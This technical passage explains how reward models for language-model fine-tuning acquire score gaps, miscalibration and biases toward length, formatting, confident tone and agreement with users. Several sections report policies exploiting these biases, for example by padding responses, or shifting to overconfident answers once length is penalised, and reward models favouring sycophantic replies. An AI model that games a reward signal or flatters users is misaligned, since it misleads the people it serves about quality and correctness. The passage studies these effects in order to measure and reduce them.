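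| Gap | Training time t |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 58 |
| 5 | 152 |

If each pair's gap were trained independently, going from a gap of 4 to 5 would take 35 times as long as going from 0 to 1. Doubling the learning rate or the number of steps would add only about ln 2, or 0.69, to a large gap. In a real network, one update changes the gaps of many pairs, so gaps that come from a common difference, such as a complete answer against a truncated one, grow much faster.

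The number of epochs also affects how well contradictory labels correct gaps that have grown too wide. In the first epoch, each pair is new to the model, and the correction works. Suppose 80 percent of labels favour a certain kind of response and the gap has reached 3. Those labels push the gap up with an average force of 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.04, while the other 20 percent push it down with a force of 0.2 × 0.953 = 0.19. The gap therefore falls back towards 1.39, where the two forces balance. In later epochs, the model can memorise individual pairs and fit each recorded choice separately, which weakens the correction. This is consistent with the overfitting that Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues saw after about one epoch. Early stopping avoids this overfitting, but may leave gaps on rare or difficult differences below their targets.

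Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which limits the score gap once the shrinkage balances the gradient. It has little effect at typical fine-tuning settings. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 400 steps, the common optimiser AdamW removes about 0.01 percent of each weight through decay.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives even a single label a finite target gap. It treats each recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − α, which serves as a soft label and gives a target gap of ln((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.05, the target is ln 19, or about 2.94. When annotators disagree, smoothing applies to the votes on both sides, so an agreement rate of p becomes p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α.

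| Agreement rate | No smoothing | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | 1.82 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.94 | 2.20 |

Label smoothing compresses the widest gaps most. It assumes the same error rate for every label, so it limits the gap as much on a question with one correct answer as on a matter of taste.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing with α = 0.1 on two small reward models. Smoothing lowered average RewardBench accuracy by 2.3 points for Gemma-2B and 0.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. (The Llama figure uses 74.70, the mean of the plain model's four category scores, because the printed average of 75.24 doesn't match them.) Gemma's largest drop was on Reasoning, from 75.4 to 72.3 percent, while Llama's Reasoning accuracy rose from 71.7 to 72.5 percent. When the gap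 exceeds 2.20, smoothing reverses the update and narrows the gap, so Xie and colleagues' description of smoothing as a uniform reduction in update size holds only for gaps well below 2.20. Their accuracy figures don't show whether smoothing improved calibration.

### Head norm, representation distance and direction

The scoring layer, or head, multiplies the final-layer vector h for a prompt and response by a vector of weights w. The gap is therefore w · (h_A − h_B), which equals

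gap = ‖w‖ × ‖h_A − h_B‖ × cos θ.

The score gap is the product of the length of the head's weight vector w (the head norm), the distance between the two responses' representations h_A and h_B, and the cosine of the angle between w and h_A − h_B. For example, a head norm of 1, a distance of 20 and a cosine of 0.1 give a gap of 2.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the first two factors in reward models built on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The standard initialisation gives the head a norm of about 1, and the norm was still near 1 after training. They explain that the head changes little because its gradient, whose size is σ(−g) times the representation distance, stays small: the distance is small early in training, and σ(−g) is small later.

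The learning rate may be enough to explain why the head norm changed so little. Hong and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and one pass through the data took 400 steps. If they used Adam, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, one pass could change the head norm by only a few percent.

Wider gaps must then come mainly from distance and direction. In the two 3-billion-parameter models that Hong and colleagues tracked, the mean and variance of the representation distance both grew during training. The distribution also became more skewed to the right, with some pairs much further apart than most. If the cosines were similar across pairs, the gaps would have the same long tail.

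However, Hong and colleagues did not report the cosines, and without them distance is an unreliable guide to the gap. If two vectors lie 20 apart at right angles to w, the gap is zero. With a head norm of 1, also separating them by 4 along w raises the gap to 4 but the distance only to 20.4. Moving them further apart at right angles to w increases the distance without changing the gap. The gap can't exceed the head norm times the distance, though, because the cosine can't exceed 1.

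### A penalty on the batch mean

Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to excessive variation in the length of h from one response to another. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

penalty = λ × (mean of all scores in the batch)².

They tested it on prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM's preferences as ground truth. The training set had 51,200 pairs, with responses from a pool of 17 language models. The test prompts were either the training prompts or new ones, and the test responses came from either the same pool or four other language models. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and a τ of 0.6 means 80 percent of pairs are in the same order.

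| Setting | Prompts | Response models | Measure | Plain loss | With BSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain | Training | Original | Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.854 |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Original | Kendall's τ | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Response-disjoint | Training | New | Kendall's τ | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New | Kendall's τ | 0.587 | 0.611 |

Ranking quality fell much more with new response models than with new prompts. BSR raised τ in the mutual-disjoint setting by 0.014 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.001 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.022 for Llama-3.2-3B. In-domain accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for all four models.

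This penalty's effect on gaps is puzzling, because subtracting the batch mean from every score reduces the penalty to zero and leaves every gap unchanged. Raising a chosen response's score by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 widens the gap by 2 without changing the penalty. For a batch of B pairs with mean score m, the penalty's derivative is λm/B for every response.

Hong and colleagues print a different gradient, which is proportional to each response's own score. This is the gradient of a penalty on the mean of the squared scores, and such a penalty would limit the gaps. For a pair with scores centred on zero and a gap of g, a penalty with weight λ adds λg²/4 to the loss. If the pair has a single label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and 3.9 for λ = 0.01.

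Over many batches, even the penalty as defined discourages offsets between prompts, though only weakly at the batch size of 128. The expected square of the batch mean equals the square of the overall mean score plus 1/B times the variance of the pairs' mean scores, where B is the batch size.

The dispersion measurements don't show whether gaps narrowed. With BSR, the lengths of the final-layer vectors varied less and stayed in a similar range across the four settings. Hong and colleagues also calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the plain loss, it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences. With BSR, it was about 33.5 on both. Two responses to the same prompt share much of what their vectors contain, and the shared part cancels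 when one score is subtracted from the other, so both measures could change without any gap changing.

Reinforcement learning results suggest that BSR did affect scores within prompts. Hong and colleagues used RLOO with two responses per prompt, so each response's advantage was its score minus the other's, and any offset shared by both scores cancelled. The policy trained against the plain reward model stopped improving, as scored by ArmoRM, about halfway through training, while the one trained against the BSR model kept improving. The rise in τ also shows that rankings changed. BSR may have changed them indirectly, through weights that all scores share, or the code may implement the gradient printed in the paper instead of the penalty.

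Losses that act directly on the gap gave mixed results. A hinge loss, max(0, m − g), stops widening a gap once it reaches the margin m. In the mutual-disjoint setting, it slightly beat the plain loss for both Llama models, with τ of 0.513 against 0.507 and 0.610 against 0.609. It did worse for both Qwen models, with 0.556 against 0.557 and 0.569 against 0.587. A loss that also pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it did worse than the plain loss in every setting, as Hong and colleagues predicted. Capping the gap therefore doesn't reliably improve generalisation, though very wide gaps may hurt it.

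On RM-Bench, strengthening BSR by raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9 to 55.7 percent and reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 87.4 to 81.9 percent, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. The plain model scored 47.8 percent on hard pairs and 88.4 percent on easy ones, but it was the Skywork team's published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have affected that comparison. A policy trained against the model with λ = 0.001 wrote shorter responses than one trained against the plain model, with an average length of 1,337 compared with 2,180. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as judge, was 9.0 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the other policy.

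### Why similar-looking responses get weaker updates

A large representation distance also makes a pair's updates larger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head is −σ(−g)(h_chosen − h_rejected), so its size is exactly

σ(−g) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖,

or prediction error times representation distance. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form. They assume that when two responses have similar final-layer vectors, those vectors also react similarly to a change in the network's weights. The size of the whole gradient is then at most

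σ(−g) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ × √(1 + L²‖w‖²),

where L limits how fast those reactions can diverge.

The bound alone doesn't guarantee that distant pairs get larger updates, so Xie and colleagues also measured the relationship. They divided out the prediction error and found that the gradient's size correlated with representation distance at 0.93 for Gemma-2B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

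The effect on the gap is stronger than the effect on the gradient. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the head by ησ(−g)(h_chosen − h_rejected). Through the head, this widens the pair's own gap by

ησ(−g) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖².

From the same starting gap, the gap for a pair with twice the distance therefore widens four times as fast. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which a pair with a larger gradient contributes proportionally more to the updates. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, but distant pairs still contribute most of that gradient.

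On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that Reasoning pairs had the smallest average representation distance and the smallest average gradient. The responses in Safety and Chat pairs were much further apart. In a typical Safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so almost every word differs. In one coding pair, the two programs differ by a single character. Both search for the largest prime factor of a composite number n, but the correct program tests whether each candidate factor is prime, while the faulty one tests n itself and so always returns 1.

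Near-duplicate responses of equal quality also lie close together, and weak updates are appropriate for them. Xie and colleagues argue that such pairs are uncommon in their data, partly because they removed pairs with identical ratings.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance gets a weight of about 2, and one at twice the average gets about 0.5. The weight is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it doesn't alter the target log-odds for a pair considered alone. It makes the head's gradient depend only on the prediction error, but a pair's own gap still widens in proportion to its distance instead of the distance squared. NormBT therefore reduces the advantage of distant pairs without removing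 it.

Xie and colleagues trained each model for one epoch on 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback (a collection of public preference datasets) or Skywork's curated preference data. They report the following RewardBench accuracies.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain | Average, NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
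| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Most of the improvement came from Reasoning. Some other scores fell. For example, Chat accuracy for Llama trained on Skywork data fell from 86.0 to 83.8 percent. In a repeat experiment with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, NormBT improved Reasoning by 5.2 points (±2.1) and the average by 1.5 (±0.6). When the plain and NormBT models disagreed about a RewardBench pair, NormBT's advantage was greatest at small distances, as the theory predicts. NormBT also chose better responses from samples of up to 402 per prompt, as judged by a larger reward model.

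Two other changes to the updates also improved Reasoning accuracy for Gemma trained on Unified-Feedback. Limiting the size of each batch's gradient raised it from 75.4 to 78.0 percent, and weighting pairs by their rating difference raised it to 78.1 percent. These gains are about half as large as NormBT's and come from single runs, so they may partly reflect chance.

So a pair of responses separated by a decisive one-line error can end up with a smaller gap than a pair that differs only in surface form. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues report gradients, distances, accuracy and the quality of chosen responses, but not final gaps. Two effects work against it. A small gap keeps the prediction error high, so a pair with a subtle difference keeps producing gradients after those of easier pairs have faded. Training can also move the two vectors apart or turn their difference towards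 w. Measuring the gaps for one-line errors and for style differences before and after NormBT would show how much of the bias remains at the end of training.

### Measured overconfidence

Overconfidence affects reinforcement learning whenever the policy trains on raw scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and doubling every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving that penalty.

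Zhang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, provides the clearest measurement of inflated gaps. For the reward models trained on majority labels, the gaps appear to have been about 1.7 times too wide on MultiPref and 1.3 times too wide on HelpSteer2. These estimates come from converting the average predicted and actual agreement to log-odds. Training on every annotation removed most of the excess, so Bradley–Terry training doesn't inevitably produce overconfidence.

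Another test of calibration is to add up the score gaps on the pairs a model misranks. A calibrated model misranks a pair with a gap of size g with probability σ(−g), so each pair adds g × σ(−g) to the expected total. This product never exceeds 0.28, its value at a gap of about 1.3. RewardBench has just under 3,000 pairs, so a calibrated model's expected total is at most about 830. The gaps on the 433 errors of Afsharrad and colleagues' plain-loss Llama model, described earlier, add up to about 1,660, so the model was substantially overconfident on RewardBench. Their ordinal model's total was only 141, which is consistent with calibration but doesn't establish it, because the test can't detect gaps that are too narrow.

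Most published figures use the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Preference data need one adjustment, which *RewardUQ* (2026) makes by including every pair a second time with its responses swapped and its label reversed. Suppose a model always gives the response it scores higher a probability of 80 percent, and that response is correct 80 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its error should be zero. But if every test pair lists the correct response first, the model gives that response 80 percent on four fifths of the pairs and 20 percent on the rest, while the observed frequency is always 100 percent. The calculated error is then 0.8 × 0.2 +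 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Adding the swapped pairs brings it to zero.

A useless model can also have a low calibration error. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the dataset's average outcome has an error of zero. With swapped pairs included, that average is 50 percent, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would appear perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is worse for this model (0.25) than for the model that is right 80 percent of the time (0.16).

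*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses. The probability that a response is the best is e^r for its score r, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the top response has a 71 percent probability of being the best, although it would beat each of the others 88 percent of the time in a pairwise comparison. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration error did not exactly match ranking them by accuracy.

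Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. For top choices, the calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If average confidence is 99 percent, a model with 95 percent accuracy can have an error as low as 4 points, but one with 70 percent accuracy has an error of at least 29.

Thies and colleagues found that a model's calibration error correlated most strongly with its accuracy on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether responses stay on topic. The correlation was weakest on Math and on Precise IF, which tests whether responses obey exact instructions. They suggest that correctness is more gradual in Safety and Focus, while a small mistake in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong. These correlations don't show how well calibrated the models were within each category. The calibration error also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish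 gaps that are too narrow from gaps that are too wide.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports calibration errors on RewardBench for models that predict ratings instead of Bradley–Terry scores. The error was 26.7 percent for a Qwen2.5-32B baseline, 10.6 percent for the ordinal model and 5.2 percent after an additional training stage with quality labels. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6 to 81.0 and then 90.9 percent, so better ranking may account for some of the drop in calibration error.

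Calibration on a benchmark with verified answers also differs from calibration to annotators. Suppose 75 percent of annotators prefer the correct answer on every pair in some domain, and a reward model gives each of these pairs a gap of 1.10, which matches the annotators' log-odds. On a benchmark that counts the correct answer as the winner every time, the model would have 100 percent accuracy at 75 percent confidence, so it would appear underconfident by 25 points. Widening the gaps would improve calibration on the benchmark but make the model overconfident about people's choices. Checking whether gaps are log-odds therefore requires held-out human choices, with enough from each domain to fit a separate calibration slope.

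## How length and style enter the spread

Training gives weight to visible features that help predict annotators' choices, such as length, formatting and how certain a response sounds. The model may apply that weight even where the feature has nothing to do with quality, as with tidy formatting in the contract-law example. This widens the spread if the sampled responses differ in that feature.

Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 60 percent of pairs, which gives a target gap of 0.41, and the two responses typically differ by 80 tokens. If the model finds no other useful feature, the score rises by roughly 0.5 per 100 tokens. On a new prompt, the policy writes responses whose lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the scores. If the rest of the score, called quality here, has a standard deviation of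 0.5 and is unrelated to length, then

spread = √(0.75² + 0.5²) = √0.8125 = 0.90,

and length supplies 0.5625 / 0.8125 = 69 percent of the variance.

When length and quality are related, their correlation ρ matters too. With a as the contribution from length and b as the contribution from quality,

spread² = a² + b² + 2ρab.

| Responses to the prompt | a | b | ρ | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
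| Lengths vary, unrelated to quality | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One-line answers, lengths vary by 3 tokens | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Longer answers tend to be better | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| Longer answers tend to be worse | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Longer answers are almost always worse | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.37 |

The weight on length is the same in every row. It adds almost nothing to the spread of one-line answers, and in the last row it reduces the spread below the 0.50 that quality alone would give. This happens whenever ρ is less than −a/(2b), which is −0.75 here. With a weaker weight of 0.1 per 100 tokens, the threshold would be −0.15.

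### Length as value and length as shortcut

Some weight on length may be justified, because a longer answer can include a step or a useful example that a shorter one leaves out. A correlation between length and score can't show whether that weight is justified. In the third row of the table, scores based on quality alone would correlate with length at 0.6.

Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of a response that differ in length but not in content. If 55 percent of people choose the longer version, its score should be 0.20 higher. If the model scores it 1.0 higher, the model over-rewards length by 0.80. The expected gap has to come from people's choices because it shouldn't be zero if readers value the fuller explanation. The comparison also depends on the rewriting, which can add or remove information along with words. Comparing responses of equal length that differ in correctness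 also tests how much weight the model gives to content.

### The first measurements

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how length relates to reward score among responses to the same prompt. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. For each prompt, they scored eight sampled responses and calculated the correlation between length and score, then averaged the correlations over all prompts. They also trained models on balanced data, discarding pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference.

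| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Accuracy, all pairs | Length correlation, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Squaring the correlations gives the rough share of score variance within prompts that is associated with length: 52 percent for WebGPT, 30 percent for Stack and 45 percent for RLCD. WebGPT's labels favored longer responses the least, but its scores correlated most strongly with length. This is probably because the correlation measures length's contribution relative to everything else in the score, and the WebGPT model, with 61.5 percent accuracy, has learned little besides length.

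Singhal and colleagues found that most score gaps on the training pairs were close to zero, and that the widest ones mostly favoured the longer response, whether or not the model ranked the pair correctly. Reinforcement learning then raised scores largely by making responses longer. On WebGPT, average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in score came from higher scores at a given length.

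The evidence is mixed on whether the longer responses were better. Simulated annotators preferred the longest of eight WebGPT samples to an ordinary sample only 48 percent of the time. Yet a policy trained with length as its only reward beat the starting policy 56 percent of the time, close to the 58 percent for a policy trained with the learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy discouraged padding and led to more descriptive answers. The simulated annotators may also favour length. On Stack, a policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per response, compared with 257 for the policy trained with the plain one, and won 57 percent of comparisons between the two. Much of the plain model's preference for length on Stack therefore does not seem to have reflected quality.

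Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate quality from length during training. Their reward model has two scoring heads, one for each, on the same final-layer vector. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. Additional loss terms raise the length head's correlation with token count, push the quality head's correlation with it towards zero and keep the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

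On OpenAssistant, a human-written and human-ranked dataset, this lowered the rank correlation between length and score from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But within pairs, the quality head still tended to score the longer response higher. Its accuracy was 82.4 percent when the chosen response was longer and 45.4 percent when it was shorter, compared with 86.8 and 39.3 percent for the plain model. The chosen response was longer in 66 percent of test pairs, so the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73 percent of them, down from 78 percent for the plain model.

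The two results are compatible because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. During training, Chen and colleagues computed one correlation over the chosen responses in a batch and another over the rejected ones. Each response is therefore compared mostly with responses to other prompts, and score offsets between prompts can cancel a length effect that remains within each pair.

### Style-controlled pairs

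*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a benchmark that varies correctness and style separately. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect response. Each response has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. "Normal" accuracy compares responses in the same style. "Easy" accuracy gives the correct response the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy gives it to the incorrect one.

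In one example, a public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. The error changed the score by 0.01 and the clause changed it by 0.19, so nearly all the spread among these three responses came from the clause.

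The main results are accuracies, but they can be used to roughly estimate the score gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in all three comparisons, each accuracy can be converted to an average gap, measured in standard deviations. The average gap in the "normal" comparison is the advantage of a correct response, and half the difference between the average gaps in the "easy" and "hard" comparisons is the effect of style.

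| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.52 | 0.86 |

An elaborate style raised the Skywork model's scores about as much as correctness did. The model's hard accuracy was lowest on mathematics, at 28.4 percent, even though the detailed answers there were only about 1.6 times as long as the short ones, compared with nearly nine times for chat. Mathematical errors often change only a little of the text, and the previous section linked such small differences to weak training updates, so even a modest style effect can exceed the score gap due to correctness.

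These averages combine the effects of length and formatting, because the Markdown versions are also longer than the plain ones. Separating the two requires counting each feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Regressing scores on these counts within each prompt would estimate how much each feature contributes to the spread.

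### Length and certainty in current reward models

Newer reward models' scores have a much weaker relationship with length, and some models penalise it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one that was nearly three times as long. They also sampled 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation between length and score within each prompt.

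| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, similar length | Correct beats wrong, correct one padded | Length correlation on AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones here, but it usually scores the padded solution higher. With the other four models, a correct solution loses more often when it is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection from training data curated to remove the preference for length. The three Skywork models give lower scores to padded solutions in mathematics but slightly higher scores to longer responses on AlpacaEval, where the extra length may contain useful content. The direction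 of a length effect measured in one domain may therefore not hold in another.

Even the largest AlpacaEval correlation, when squared, accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance within prompts, compared with 30 to 52 percent in Singhal and colleagues' models. The comparison is inexact because the two studies sampled from different policies. The correlation can also average near zero because it is positive on some prompts and negative on others, and both widen the spread.

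Expressed certainty has a larger effect. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of otherwise unchanged answers. Hedging correct answers this way reduced the models' accuracy against unhedged wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also penalised hedging on wrong answers, where it should help. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4 percent of the time. A policy is likely to mix hedged and confident answers mainly on questions it finds difficult, so this penalty would widen the spread there and have little effect on easy questions.

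To change the scores, Fein and colleagues removed directions from the final-layer vectors. For hedging, they averaged the vectors of hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the averages as a direction p of length 1, and subtracted each vector's component along it. With w as the scoring head's weights, the gap between A and B then changes by

−(w · p)(p · (h_A − h_B)),

so it changes only if the head gives weight to that direction and the two responses differ along it. The next table shows the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 after each removal. "Position" is the direction for where the selected answer stood in a list of options.

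| Reward model | Unmodified | Length removed | Hedging removed | Position removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 10.07 | 7.64 | 6.94 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.49 | 2.95 | 2.76 |

In another Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap from 20.2 to 5.2, but this removal changed each Skywork model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Fein and colleagues regard the narrower gaps as consistent with removing spurious correlations. The position results are a reason for caution about that interpretation. RewardBench 2 consists mostly of free-form responses, which offer little position bias to remove, yet removing the position direction still cut the average gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B by 35 percent. The removed directions probably overlap with the direction the model uses for general quality, so removing them would shrink most gaps without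 changing their order, much like a change of scale.

### Agreement, flattery and refusals

A reward model's weight on agreement affects the spread only when the user has expressed a view. Fein and colleagues added a wrong answer suggested by the user to questions whose answers each reward model had otherwise ranked correctly. The models then favoured the suggested answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement often also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured agreement fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent when the user was wrong, and from 57.0 to 16.8 percent when the user was right.

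These rates show which response scored higher but not by how much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the gap directly, using 64 responses that agree with a user's misconception and 64 that correct it. For a substantial share of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. In a set split evenly like this, a difference of d between the two groups' averages adds d²/4 to the variance, so a 2-point difference would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.

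Two other experiments show how a model fitted to preferences can learn to reward flattery. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset as a strong but unreliable sign of the chosen response, then tested the models on flattering wrong answers. The plain Bradley–Terry model was vulnerable to the phrase, and its accuracy on unaltered examples was generally the lowest of the methods compared. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits explicit weights to graded features of a response. The preferences came from a Gemma language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

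The decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal are different features, so their effects on the score need to be measured separately. RM-Bench includes 284 harmful requests that the model should refuse and 157 harmless ones that only sound alarming. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get at most 64 percent of these right. The Skywork model in the RM-Bench table above averaged 95.7 percent on safety, so its scores must depend on the request. But this test compares refusing with complying, so it doesn't measure how much an apology, a lecture or an offer of alternatives adds to the score. Measuring that would require several refusals of the same request that give the same reasons but differ in wording. Such differences could matter, since a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref involved a choice between two refusals.

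### What the remedies remove

Balancing the training pairs by length removes the correlation between length and preference that teaches the model to give length weight. If balancing worked perfectly in the opening example, the spread would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. But it can discard pairs in which a thorough answer deservedly won, and it leaves less data for learning other features. Both effects may have contributed to the 8.9-point drop in accuracy on WebGPT. On RLCD, the length correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, perhaps because the model had learned other features that longer responses tend to have.

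Singhal and colleagues had more success when they added training pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred to a response taken from another prompt. On WebGPT, the length correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 percent. These pairs train the model to score relevant responses higher, so they may lower the correlation partly by increasing the spread that comes from things other than length.

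Developers can match responses more closely by rewriting them. They can train on a short and a long version of the same answer with a soft label of 0.5, which sets the target score gap to zero. But if 60 percent of readers would prefer the long version, that preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41, which the label removes. If the rewrite drops a necessary warning, training also teaches the model that the warning has no value.

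A separate length head and post-hoc regression can both remove quality related to length along with the shortcut. In the case above where longer answers tend to be better (ρ = 0.6), quality rises by 0.2 per 100 tokens, so a regression of score on length finds a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Subtracting this length effect reduces the spread from 1.12 to 0.5 × √(1 − 0.36) = 0.40. Quality alone would have given a spread of 0.50, so the correction has removed 36 percent of the variance in quality.

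Regression on responses pooled from many prompts can also fail to remove the effect of length among responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested an existing calibration method of this kind on AlpacaEval. It reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 in the pooled data, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so the correction replaced a weak preference for long responses with a stronger preference for short ones.

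Removing a length direction from the vectors did better by this measure, reducing the average size within prompts to 0.04. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, so it may also include other differences between those responses. For four of the five models, the best of 64 responses chosen after the removal beat the original choice in more than half of length-controlled comparisons. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it won only 46 percent, which suggests that the removal took away something useful.

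Explicit weights make the correction more direct. *From Constitutions to Control* either penalizes the weight on sycophancy to reduce it, or requires weights to be at least zero for desirable features and at most zero for undesirable ones. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the same text's ratings when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. Some difference remained, partly because the automatic grading of sycophancy was imprecise.

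Correcting for length can also shift the policy towards another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At 4 points, the penalty alone contributes 6 points to the spread for a length deviation of 150 tokens, now in favour of short responses. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

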